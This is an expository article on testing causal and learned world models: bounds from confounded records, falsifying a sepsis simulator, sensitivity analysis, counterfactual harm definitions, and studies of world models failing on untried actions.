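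*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error of methods that learn only from the records. If two models fit the records equally well but disagree about 40 per cent of possible interventions, any such method will be wrong about at least 20 per cent of interventions, on average, in at least one world that fits the records. The bound is half the largest disagreement between models that fit the records equally well, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

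They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time.

Conclusions about untaken actions therefore need assumptions from outside the records. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that no assumption strong enough to support the step from experiments to counterfactual claims in general can be statistically verified. This is true even when the time order of all the variables is known.

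### Bounds without causal assumptions

Records that can't determine a risk may still limit it. The econometrician Charles Manski published worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990, and they follow from splitting the recorded situations into two groups. For an action a,

P(harm if a is imposed) = P(harm and a) + P(no a, but a would have caused harm).

The records supply P(harm and a), since someone took the action in those cases and the outcome is known. The other term concerns situations in which people did something else. It can't be less than 0, and it can't exceed the share of those situations, 1 − P(a). Hence

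P(harm and a) ≤ P(harm if a is imposed) ≤ P(harm and a) + 1 − P(a).

Suppose the action appears in 10 per cent of the records, and 2 per cent of those cases end in harm. Then P(harm and a) is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the risk under the imposed action lies between 0.2 and 90.2 per cent. A world model that predicts 0.1 per cent is refuted, because the risk would be 0.2 per cent even if the action would have been harmless in every situation where it was not taken. Predictions of 1 per cent and 50 per cent are both consistent with the records.

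The gap between the bounds is always 1 − P(a). The table keeps the 2 per cent harm rate and varies how often people took the action.

| Share of records with the action | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Anyone who has only the gentle vehicle's own runs has no records of the action, so their bounds are 0 and 1 and they cannot refute any prediction.

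The bounds can show that a model understates a risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it, but they rarely support a safety proof. A proof needs a low upper limit on the risk, and 90.2 per cent is too high.

They also depend on people having sometimes taken the action where it fails. Suppose a hard stop counts as a failure if it takes more than 25 metres. The drivers in the opening example braked hard at 10 per cent of stops and never failed, so the bounds on the failure rate if they always braked hard are 0 and 90 per cent. The true rate is 30 per cent, but a model that predicts no failures also fits these bounds. If the drivers had been less careful and braked hard on some wet roads too, their records could have refuted the false model.

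With a finite number of records, an analyst also has to allow for chance. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records include the action, and 20 of those 1,000 end in harm. If the model's 0.1 per cent were right, one would expect at most 10 of the 10,000 records to include the action and end in harm. The chance of seeing 20 or more would be about 0.3 per cent at most, so these records are strong evidence against the model.

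The number of records needed depends heavily on the statistical method. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the known range of each outcome, would require about 1.5 million records to reject the same prediction at the 5 per cent level.

### Testing a simulator of sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues used such bounds to build a general test for *digital twins*, simulation models meant to predict how a real process responds to interventions. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes that would follow if someone imposed those actions on the real process. A twin can meet this definition without predicting each individual case correctly.

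Records can't certify that a twin is correct in this sense, because certification would determine the distributions that the records leave open. Cornish and colleagues therefore use the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. They look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct and that records could show to be false, such as "The twin's average lies within the bounds." If the records show that one of these statements is false, the twin is incorrect, however badly confounded the records are, but passing any number of these tests doesn't show that the twin is correct.

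Manski's bounds are often too wide for sequences of actions, since few people in the records follow any particular sequence from start to finish. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by also using what happened along the way. Suppose the question is what a four-hour treatment plan would do for patients whose blood pressure stays low under it. Their method works as follows:

1. Follow each recorded patient until the treatment first departs from the plan, or to the end if it never does.
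2. Keep the patients whose blood pressure was low up to that point.
3. For each one who received the whole plan, use the actual outcome.
4. For each of the others, use the lowest possible outcome to calculate the lower bound and the highest possible outcome to calculate the upper bound.

The true average for the group must lie between the two resulting averages. If 60 per cent of the patients kept in step 2 received the whole plan, the bounds span 40 per cent of the possible range, even if only 10 per cent of all patients received it. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can give tighter bounds without further assumptions.

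They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology. The real data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They extracted the first four hours of data on 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each had five dose bands, which gave 25 possible actions per hour.

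They used 583 patients to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They chose 721 combinations of a physiological quantity, a time, a treatment sequence and a patient group. For each combination they tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was not too low and that it was not too high, which made 1,442 hypotheses in total. They then simulated 26,115 trajectories with Pulse. They clipped each quantity, in both the real and the simulated data, to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of comparable patients among the 583, because the bounds need a lowest and a highest value.

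They rejected 85 hypotheses, with at most a 5 per cent chance of even one false rejection in the whole set.

| Quantity | Hypotheses | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium in the blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 70 | 3 |
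| Bicarbonate in the blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

(The paper's text gives the number of quantities with rejections as ten, but its table lists these nine. The full table also adds up to 1,522 hypotheses instead of 1,442. The difference matches the 80 hypotheses about arterial pH, none of which the researchers rejected.)

Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. A developer can use this to decide what to repair, and a doctor to decide which outputs to distrust.

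The intermediate observations made a clear difference. When Cornish and colleagues repeated the study with Manski's original bounds, which do not use those observations, they rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses, about 3 per cent instead of 6. Hoeffding's inequality, which they used for the main results, was again conservative. Replacing it with an approximate method based on resampling the data raised the number of rejections from 85 to 281.

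Pulse lets users set only seven starting values, including heart rate and systolic blood pressure, and uses defaults for the rest. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that start at a default, so some of the errors may come from the starting point rather than the simulated response to fluids and drugs. The rejections therefore don't show that Pulse mishandles the treatments. None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate were rejected, but that doesn't show that Pulse gets heart rate right.

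### When a close match misleads

Comparing the twin's output directly with patients who received the same treatment is simpler but can mislead. Cornish and colleagues show this with bicarbonate levels in two groups of patients. In one group, the twin's averages were close to those of the treated patients, but the test refuted the twin after the first hour. In the other, the averages were farther apart, but the test did not refute the twin at any of the four hours.

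How well records can test a twin depends on how many patients received the treatment. Suppose an outcome ranges from 0 to 1, and its average among treated patients is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the group received the treatment, the average if everyone were treated must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a twin that predicts 0.6 is wrong. If only 30 per cent received it, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.85. A twin that predicts 0.8 could then be right, because doctors may have chosen the treatment for patients whose outcomes under it would be lower than those of the other patients.

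The same thing happened with glucose. The histograms of real and simulated values looked almost the same for two combinations of group and treatment, but the test rejected the twin for only one of them.

These results apply to the population in the records. Cornish and colleagues warn that their test may mislead if the process changes between testing and deployment. For the vehicle, this would include a change in climate or tyres. The recorded action must also match the action in the model. If drivers who "brake hard" demand only 6 m/s², their stops don't test a claim about braking at 8 m/s².

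### Assuming that nothing is hidden

An analyst who wants more than bounds has to assume something about how people chose the recorded actions. The usual assumption, *no unmeasured confounding*, is that people chose each action based only on what the records contain, apart from randomness unrelated to the outcome.

In the example where 2 per cent of the recorded uses end in harm, suppose the choice of action had nothing to do with the risk. The action would then have been just as risky, on average, in the situations where people avoided it, so the risk under the imposed action is 2 per cent. Enough records would therefore also refute a model that predicts 1 per cent, which the bounds did not rule out. Where the choice depended on recorded conditions, the analyst makes the comparison separately for each condition, as with the patients' blood pressure. This works only if people took the action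 under every condition that matters. If the records include the road surface but no one braked hard on a wet road, the analyst cannot use them to estimate the risk of hard braking on wet roads.

The assumption holds by design in a randomised trial or when a system randomises its own actions. Cornish and colleagues prove that it also holds when the recorded history and the action fully determine what happens next, because no hidden factor can then affect the outcome. They suggest this condition may be reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings. For example, braking distance would meet it if the records included the grip of the road.

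In most other settings the assumption is doubtful, and the records can't confirm it, though they can sometimes refute related assumptions. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents tests of whether a proposed diagram of causes and effects is correct. These tests can work with a single extreme event.

### Allowing for a limited amount of confounding

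*Sensitivity analysis* falls between the bounds and the assumption that nothing is hidden. The analyst assumes that confounding exists but is no stronger than some limit, then varies the limit to see when the conclusion changes. Cornish and colleagues mention several methods that assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the choice of action.

A simpler version limits the difference in risk. Let r be the harm rate where people took the action, and suppose that in the other situations the action would have been at most Γ times as risky and at least 1/Γ times as risky. The risk under the imposed action then lies between

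P(a) · r + (1 − P(a)) · r/Γ and P(a) · r + (1 − P(a)) · Γr,

as long as Γr is at most 1. With the action in 10 per cent of records and r at 2 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Limit Γ | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk | Model that predicts 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no confounding) | 2% | 2% | Refuted |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.8% | Refuted |
| 5 | 0.56% | 9.2% | Survives |
| None | 0.2% | 90.2% | Survives |

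The conclusion about the model changes at Γ = 2.25. Someone defending the 1 per cent prediction must therefore argue that people took the action mainly where it was more than twice as risky as elsewhere, a claim an expert can discuss. For a safety proof that needs the risk to be at most 5 per cent, the critical value is about 2.7. In this case, the concern is that people avoided the action where it was dangerous, as the drivers did on wet roads.

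But Γ has to come from outside the records, because two worlds with very different values of Γ can produce the same data. If the true value is above the chosen limit, the narrower bounds may be wrong.

The form of the limit also matters. The drivers' 100 hard stops included no failures, so r is 0 in their records, and any multiple of 0 is 0. If that rate is taken at face value, this version would accept the false 25-metre model for every finite Γ. An engineer could instead assume that hard braking would have failed in at most some share of the other 900 stops. The overall failure rate is then at most 9 per cent if that share is 10 per cent, and at most 45 per cent if it is 50 per cent. The true share is one in three, but the drivers' records are equally consistent with all three shares.

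## Which claims stay untestable after the action is tried?

An engineer who distrusts the drivers' records can run a trial of 1,000 stops from 20 m/s, flipping a coin before each one to choose between hard and gentle braking. The flips are independent of the road surface, so about 30 per cent of the hard stops take 50 metres, which refutes the model's prediction of 25 metres.

A claim about one past stop is harder to settle. On Tuesday morning the car braked gently behind a van, and nobody can repeat that moment to see whether a hard stop would have been 75 metres shorter. The trial can still be used to work out a probability. Gentle stops always take 100 metres and 70 per cent of hard stops take 25, so if Tuesday's stop was typical, there is a 70 per cent chance that a hard stop would have been 75 metres shorter. When the outcome is uncertain under both actions, experiments may not determine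 even the probability.

### A deer on the road

Suppose a deer jumps in front of a car that can either brake or swerve right. In thousands of such emergencies, a coin flip determines the manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre ends in a collision half the time. At least two possible worlds would produce this result.

In one scenario, the outcome depends only on distance. Half the deer appear too close for either braking or swerving to avoid them, and the rest appear far enough away for either to work. In the other scenario, the outcome depends on how the deer behave. Half of them freeze, so braking comes too late but swerving avoids them. The other half keep running to the right, where a swerving car hits them and a braking car does not.

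| The emergency ends in a collision | If distance decides | If behaviour decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whichever manoeuvre the car makes | 50% | 0% |
| Under neither manoeuvre | 50% | 0% |
| Only if the car swerves | 0% | 50% |
| Only if the car brakes | 0% | 50% |
| *Collision rate when swerving* | 50% | 50% |
| *Collision rate when braking* | 50% | 50% |

In the first world, swerving never causes a collision that braking would have avoided, while in the second it does so in 50 per cent of emergencies. More trials would only make the estimates of the two collision rates more precise.

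The rates do limit the share. Let s be the collision rate when swerving and b the rate when braking. Swerving cannot have caused more collisions than happened, or have harmed anyone whom braking would have harmed too. If swerving has the higher rate, it must have caused at least the difference. Hence

max(0, s − b) ≤ share harmed by swerving ≤ min(s, 1 − b).

With both rates at 50 per cent, the limits are 0 and 50 per cent, so the two worlds are the extremes.

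Nobody can test both manoeuvres in the same emergency. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) formalise this in *Counterfactual Realizability* by assuming that a unit, such as a patient or a single emergency, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effect, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second attempt would amount to testing a new patient.

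Experiments can settle some claims that formally count as counterfactual. Suppose drivers signal which manoeuvre they are about to make, and a coin then decides what the car does. The records show how swerving turns out in emergencies where the driver would have braked. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample this way. These do not include the joint distribution of the outcomes that one case would have under two actions. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) likewise notes that experiments do not determine the probability of such a pair of outcomes without an added assumption.

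One such assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means that swerving never causes a collision that braking would have avoided. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes this "no harm" condition as an assumption because no trial can measure the share of cases in which swerving causes harm, which the condition sets to zero. A trial can sometimes refute it. For example, if 60 per cent of swerves and 50 per cent of braking attempts ended in collisions, swerving would have caused harm in at least 10 per cent of cases. If the two rates are equal, the trial cannot refute the assumption in either world. The assumption then puts the share harmed at 0 per cent, which is wrong if the deer's behaviour determines the outcome.

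### What an experiment can verify

Ibeling and Icard proved that experiments cannot confirm any assumption that would settle all such counterfactual questions. Their proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that makes "nearby" precise, and the deer example is small enough to picture.

If we ignore which manoeuvre drivers choose for themselves, a complete set of experimental results is the two rates b and s, or a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. A hypothesis about the results is a set of such points. It is *statistically verifiable* if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis never exceeds a fixed limit when it is false and approaches 1 when it is true.

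The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the *open* sets, in which every point has some room around it that is also in the set. "Swerving ends in a collision more than 40 per cent of the time" is open. If the true rate is 41 per cent, for example, every rate within half a point also satisfies the hypothesis, and enough trials will separate 41 from 40. A hypothesis that the rate is exactly 50 per cent is not open, and it can't be verified because no number of trials can exclude 50.0001 per cent.

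A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that has no points in the set. A line across the square is nowhere dense. A *meager* set is the union of a finite or infinite sequence of nowhere dense sets. It contains no open region, so any hypothesis that lies inside it is unverifiable, unless no world satisfies the hypothesis.

The upper and lower limits on the share harmed coincide only on the four edges of the square, where b or s is exactly 0 or 1. The edges are a meager set, and everywhere else several shares fit the same results. Braking that never failed would put the results on an edge, but no finite number of successful stops can rule out a failure rate of one in a billion.

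Ibeling and Icard prove the general version, which covers models with infinitely many variables and a learner who sees a new result from every conceivable experiment at each step. They show that the experimental results that would determine every counterfactual fact form a meager set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem had already shown that these exceptions have measure zero. The topological theorem adds that nobody could verify that their own case is an exception.

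The proof takes results that are off the edges and changes the world behind them. In the deer example, we can start with the world where distance decides and take a share ε of all emergencies out of each of its two groups. We change one share so that only swerving ends in a collision, and the other so that only braking does. Both collision rates stay at 50 per cent, but swerving now causes harm in a share ε of emergencies, where ε can be anything up to 50 per cent.

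To remove this ambiguity in general, an assumption would have to either restrict the possible experimental results to a meager (topologically small) set or choose among worlds with identical results, as monotonicity does here. Experiments cannot verify either kind of assumption.

### Specifications that compare outcomes

A specification needs a counterfactual claim when it defines harm by comparison, but not when it concerns only what happens, as in "the vehicle never reaches an obstacle while still moving". According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. The paper compares the outcome with that of a chosen default action, such as a placebo when judging a medicine or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision.

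Ammann's limit on harm compared with doing nothing could apply to the difference in risk, which a trial can measure, or to the share of cases that the system made worse, which a trial generally cannot. If braking is the default, the difference in risk from swerving is zero in both deer worlds, but the share of cases made worse is 0 per cent in one and 50 per cent in the other.

An existing learning method already uses the second reading. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract β times an action's *harm rate* from its average outcome. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under the action than under a reference action. In a four-patient example, surgery at both time steps gives a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of 1/2, while surgery at only the first step gives 29 and a harm rate of 1/4.

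The harm rate depends on the correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. For normally distributed outcomes, it is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)).

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose surgery is better than medication by 1 on average, both standard deviations are 1, and β is 10.

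| Assumed correlation ρ | Harm rate of surgery | Surgery's advantage after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 31% | −2.1 |
| 0 | 24% | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 16% | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | +0.9 |
| 1 | 0% | +1.0 |

The learner should choose surgery if ρ is above about 0.7 and medication if it is below. No trial comparing surgery with medication can determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend varying it over a plausible range to see whether the conclusion changes.

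A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting the total risk. The share harmed by swerving never exceeds s, so proving that s is at most 1 per cent also proves that the share harmed is at most 1 per cent. This is practical where harm is rare. In the deer emergencies, half the cases end in a collision under either manoeuvre, so a 1 per cent limit would forbid both manoeuvres even if swerving harmed nobody.

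### Should anyone make such claims?

Dawid objects in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000) that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In a 2022 comment on Dawid's approach to causality, Shpitser describes an alternative that uses graphs, interventions and decisions but no counterfactual quantities.

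The objection is strong for decisions. A car that must choose now needs only the two collision rates. These rates are equal, and learning that the deer's behaviour determines the outcome would not make either manoeuvre better. If the car could detect whether the deer was frozen or running, it would need separate rates for each case, which a trial can also measure.

Judging a past decision is different, because the two collision rates are not enough. Suppose the car swerved, hit the deer and injured a passenger, who asks whether the swerve was to blame. If the deer's distance determines whether the car hits it, the swerve is never to blame, because braking would also have ended in a collision. The swerve is always to blame if the deer's behaviour determines this, since braking would then have avoided the collision. A definition of harm to a particular person therefore has to compare that person's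 own outcomes under both actions.

Dawid called such paired outcomes metaphysical and fatalistic. Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, replied by deriving the pairs from real background factors. Whether the deer ran on is such a factor, and it gives the passenger's question a definite answer even if nobody recorded whether it did. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes, however, that a counterfactual can be well specified even when no available experiment can measure it. A safety specification that contains such a counterfactual may therefore be meaningful and still require a number that nobody can check.

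### Borrowing the missing link from physics

Knowing how a system works can sometimes supply that number. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) studies *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), learned world models that predict a compact numerical summary of the next image instead of its pixels. In its main example, a boat picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it, and the question is where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current.

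The paper first proves that ordinary records alone cannot determine what the outcome would have been under the other action. In two imagined worlds, the outcome y under one action is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Under the other action, the outcome would have been y in the first world and 1 − y in the second. Each action's outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds, so even unlimited records could not distinguish the two worlds.

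If y is 0.9, the alternative outcome is therefore 0.9 or 0.1. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.4 in both cases, and any other guess is farther off in one of them. In general, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below (y − ½)², which averages 1/12 over all values of y. Always guessing ½, without looking at y, achieves the same error.

A generative model, which produces outcomes from random noise, can be used to estimate what would have happened under the other action by inferring the noise behind an observed outcome and reusing it. This estimate still depends on an untestable assumption, because training does not determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under the other.

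The added assumption is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as the boat's propulsion and the current do. They then affect each other only through the change of position or speed they have already caused, which is small over a short time. This justifies a simple rule, in which μ is the world model's ordinary prediction:

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome under a + μ(a′) − μ(a).

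Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading north will move 10 metres north, but the boat also drifts 3 metres east. If the model predicts 10 metres south for a southward heading, the rule adds the same 3 metres east to that prediction. The upper bound on the rule's squared error, as a fraction of the variance caused by the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the duration, so halving a short duration cuts that fraction to about a quarter. No method that uses the same information can improve on that rate in the worst case.

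The researchers tested the rule in simulators, where they could replay the same disturbance with a different action and see the true counterfactual outcome. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in those outcomes that the predictions explain. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a machine that carries liquid), the rule raised R² from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent without retraining the world models.

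A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the outcome reached only about 50 per cent. The rule's R² fell to between −15 and 6 per cent when its outcomes came from other disturbances, so the gain came from the outcome's information about the particular case. The rule also found an action that would have reached a goal in 35–69 per cent of cases, compared with 14–23 per cent for a planner that had the simulator but not the outcome.

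The rule fails when the disturbance scales the command instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the force demanded. With such a fault in the robot hand, R² fell to about −12 per cent, compared with 41–42 per cent for the uncorrected models. If recorded outcomes vary more under larger commands, the disturbance may be scaling the command, but records cannot confirm that the disturbance is separate from the commanded force. Confirming this requires knowledge of how the disturbance enters, a simulator, or trials of two actions under the same disturbance.

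The paper gives braking on ice as one example of where the assumption fails. In the running example, Tuesday's gentle stop on the slippery road took 100 metres, exactly as the world model predicted. The rule therefore makes no correction. It estimates that an emergency stop would have taken 100 + 25 − 100 = 25 metres (75 metres shorter than the gentle stop), but the car would have needed 50 metres.

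## Do learned world models fail on actions their tests did not cover?

Records with no examples of an action cannot show that a world model is wrong about it, but the model may still be right. A model trained on gentle stops might also predict hard stops correctly. Researchers can find out by trying the action in a simulator or on a test robot and comparing the result with the prediction.

Learned models also mispredict actions that their training data cover well, for instance because they misread an image or because small errors build up over a long prediction. An error on an untried action may therefore have a cause other than missing coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, a study has to change the coverage and keep everything else the same.

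### A wall that random driving misses

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to simulate an environment. A planner uses the program to search for good actions. Developers accept the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

In the main experiment, a simulated cart starts near position 0 on a line, and a controller pushes it left or right for 80 steps. The cart receives a reward of about 0.3 per step to the left of −6 and about 1 per step to the right of 12. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward, and the cart stops at once if it reaches the wall. The faulty model is identical to the simulator except that it has no wall.

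The planner tries many sequences of pushes in its model, carries out the first push of the best sequence, then plans again. With the faulty model, it pushes the cart right until the cart hits the wall. The model still predicts that the next push will carry the cart through the wall, so the planner keeps pushing right and the cart stays pinned until the episode ends. This happened in every episode at every wall position.

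The acceptance test compares the model with runs in which the cart receives random pushes. These runs rarely take the cart far, so most never reach a distant wall. The formula for missing a rare event then gives the chance that every run in a test misses the wall. In the last column, the same planner earns 17.77 with the correct model.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Chance that 100 runs all miss it | Planner's reward with the faulty model |
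| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 32% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 79% | 0.94 |

Aguilar Martín also ran the 40-run test 300 times with the wall at 8. The faulty model passed 67 per cent of the time, which agrees with the formula within sampling error.

With the correct model, the planner goes left and collects the smaller reward. It did not touch the wall in any of its 20 episodes at any position. Its records therefore contain no evidence that the wall exists, even though its decision to go left depends on the wall.

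The same test gave different results when the model's drag was wrong everywhere. When drag was twice the true value, every random run revealed the error and the model never passed. When drag was 3 per cent too high, the model passed 99.7 per cent of the time, but the error did not hurt the planner's performance. A stricter tolerance catches more drag errors, but it does not help detect the missing wall, because the model without the wall is accurate everywhere else.

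A passed test does certify something about the model if neither the model nor the real system changes too sharply between neighbouring points. Under that condition, Aguilar Martín identifies a region of states and actions where the test would very probably have exposed an error as large as the one at the wall. Only 1.9 per cent of the pinned planner's queries to its model fell in this region.

The damage also depends on the planner. A planner that searched with the cross-entropy method instead seldom considered action sequences that crossed the wall, and its losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had no better information about the wall, and a search that misses rewards that the model wrongly predicts can also miss real ones.

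### What a language model infers from a few collisions

In the next experiments, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it wrote the world models. Their instructions gave the equations of motion but left out the wall at position 8. For each program, they also received a separate sample of 40 random runs and could revise the program until it matched them. Twenty of these samples happened to contain no collision, and all 20 resulting programs had no wall, passed the test perfectly and left the planner pinned. When the instructions mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were exact.

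When the sample did contain a collision, the language models usually inferred the general rule that the cart stops at position 8 however fast it arrives. Across the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop, they recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. These attempts are not independent, because both models were often given the same sample. Every attempt succeeded on 50 of the 56 samples, or 89 per cent (95 per cent interval 78 to 96 per cent). Four of the six failed attempts had the correct stop but added one that does not exist on the other side of the pendulum, where the samples contained no evidence against it.

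This comparison isolates the effect of missing coverage, because the language models, instructions and test stayed the same and chance decided which samples contained a collision. One collision was often enough to turn a useless world model into an exact one. This may not hold for other language models. In a small check with three samples per environment, Qwen3-Coder-30B never recovered the rule, and the test rejected its attempts.

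The result also did not extend to two dimensions. In another simulation, a point moves across a plane with two round patches that stop it. In 156 attempts from samples that included contact with a patch, the language models never recovered the rule. A square patch, a tripled budget with extra guidance, and a different family of language models made no difference. The programs most often replaced the patch with a threshold on a single coordinate.

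Missing coverage does not explain this failure. Aguilar Martín added evidence from more sides of the patch until a three-line least-squares fit recovered the circle from every sample, but the language model still recovered it from none. The fit had the advantage of assuming that the patch was a circle. When the language model was given both the shape and the location, it found the remaining number in all 20 cases, so its difficulty was working out what kind of rule the data followed and where the rule applied.

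In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left out a board game's tie-break rule, which decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of those between competent planners. A model without the rule can match every sampled transition and be right about at least 98 per cent of the states the planner visits. Over 4,800 games, a planner with such a model won 40.4 per cent, while one with the full rules won 49.5 per cent. The language models never inferred the rule, even from examples chosen to show it.

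The same paper includes a small game with hidden information, called Beacon, and a deliberately faulty model of it. The model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but then lost every game. When a game played by a trusted planner replaced one of the 2,000, the test found four mismatches and rejected the model, because the new game reached the situations that mattered.

Both papers have a single author, and their simulations are small and designed so that the missing rule matters. Their main tests also use random actions, which have some chance of reaching the wall. If the records came from a policy that always drove left, the 79 per cent in the table would be 100 per cent.

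### Models that ignore the action

The faulty cart model still responds correctly to every push away from the wall. A neural network can fail more broadly by making the same prediction whatever action it receives. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when all the training data come from one policy.

Suppose that the policy always takes the action π(s) in state s, and that T(s, a) is the true next state after action a. Now consider a model that predicts

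T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s)).

This model ignores the action a, but its training error is zero because a always equals π(s) in the data. A model of the gently braking vehicle could learn that the vehicle slows at 2 m/s² whenever an obstacle is near, and predict the same deceleration for an emergency stop.

Real policies are less rigid, but some come close. In Push-T, a standard task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When an expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next position well without using the action. To look for this effect, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was more uniform. They add that a small change does not by itself mean the prediction is wrong.

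They then tested models on eight new tasks in four simulated environments. Each position and action in the new tasks lies within the range of the training data, but many combinations of positions and actions are rare in that data. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to lay the block across the target to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal, it has to push the block away from the target.

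Five of the models predict from images. Three others receive the true positions and angles, so their errors cannot come from misinterpreting an image. The table shows how often a planner succeeded with LeWorldModel, which learns from images, and with a similar predictor that received the true state.

| Task | LeWorldModel, from images | Similar predictor, from the true state |
| --- | --- | --- |
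| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 71% |
| Anti-goal | 57% | 81% |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 27% | 74% |
| Move around without touching the peg | 28% | 92% |
| Extract the peg | 6% | 17% |

Much of LeWorldModel's drop from 85 to 27 per cent on Avoid-T probably comes from how it represents the image, although the drop looks like a case of the ignored action. The predictor with the true state had the same gaps in its training data and succeeded every time. Another image model, which was also trained to work out the action from successive images, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on both Avoid-T and Push-T.

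Tasks that involve contact are better evidence of errors about the effects of actions, because success fell even when the true state was provided. The predictor's error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, and 54 times as large when extracting the peg as when inserting it. The first ratio is so high partly because the error on Push-T was tiny. Free movement follows much the same rule everywhere, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the object.

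The study can therefore separate errors of vision from errors about dynamics. But because the researchers did not retrain any model on the missing combinations, the effect of missing coverage cannot be fully separated from the effect of difficulty. Extracting a peg may be harder to predict than inserting one.

### Retraining the same models on more varied actions

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that generate a video of what a robot will do after a given sequence of commands. For each of 1,750 queries, they ran the same commands in a simulator and compared the robot's hands in the generated video with those in the simulator's video.

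Some queries repeated an expert's demonstration. The others used an expert's commands from a different starting state, slightly altered commands, commands from a learned policy, or commands sampled from the whole feasible range. Software estimated each hand's position from the video, with an average error of about 3 millimetres on the reference videos.

After training on expert demonstrations alone, all six models did worse on the other commands. The error in the path of the hands was 10 to 35 millimetres larger, and the share of visibly broken videos was 3 to 7 percentage points higher. Some videos looked plausible but showed a movement that nobody had commanded.

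Chen and colleagues also trained the same six models on data that included these other kinds of commands, keeping the number of training updates and the test queries the same. The table gives the average error over all queries, including a fixed penalty for each broken video.

| Model | Expert demonstrations only | More varied commands | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamDojo | 31.3 mm | 23.7 mm | 24% |
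| CtrlWorld | 37.9 mm | 29.3 mm | 23% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 55.1 mm | 44.5 mm | 19% |
| LingBotVA | 57.2 mm | 44.6 mm | 22% |
| Motus | 70.8 mm | 37.1 mm | 48% |
| Cosmos3 | 98.9 mm | 79.9 mm | 19% |

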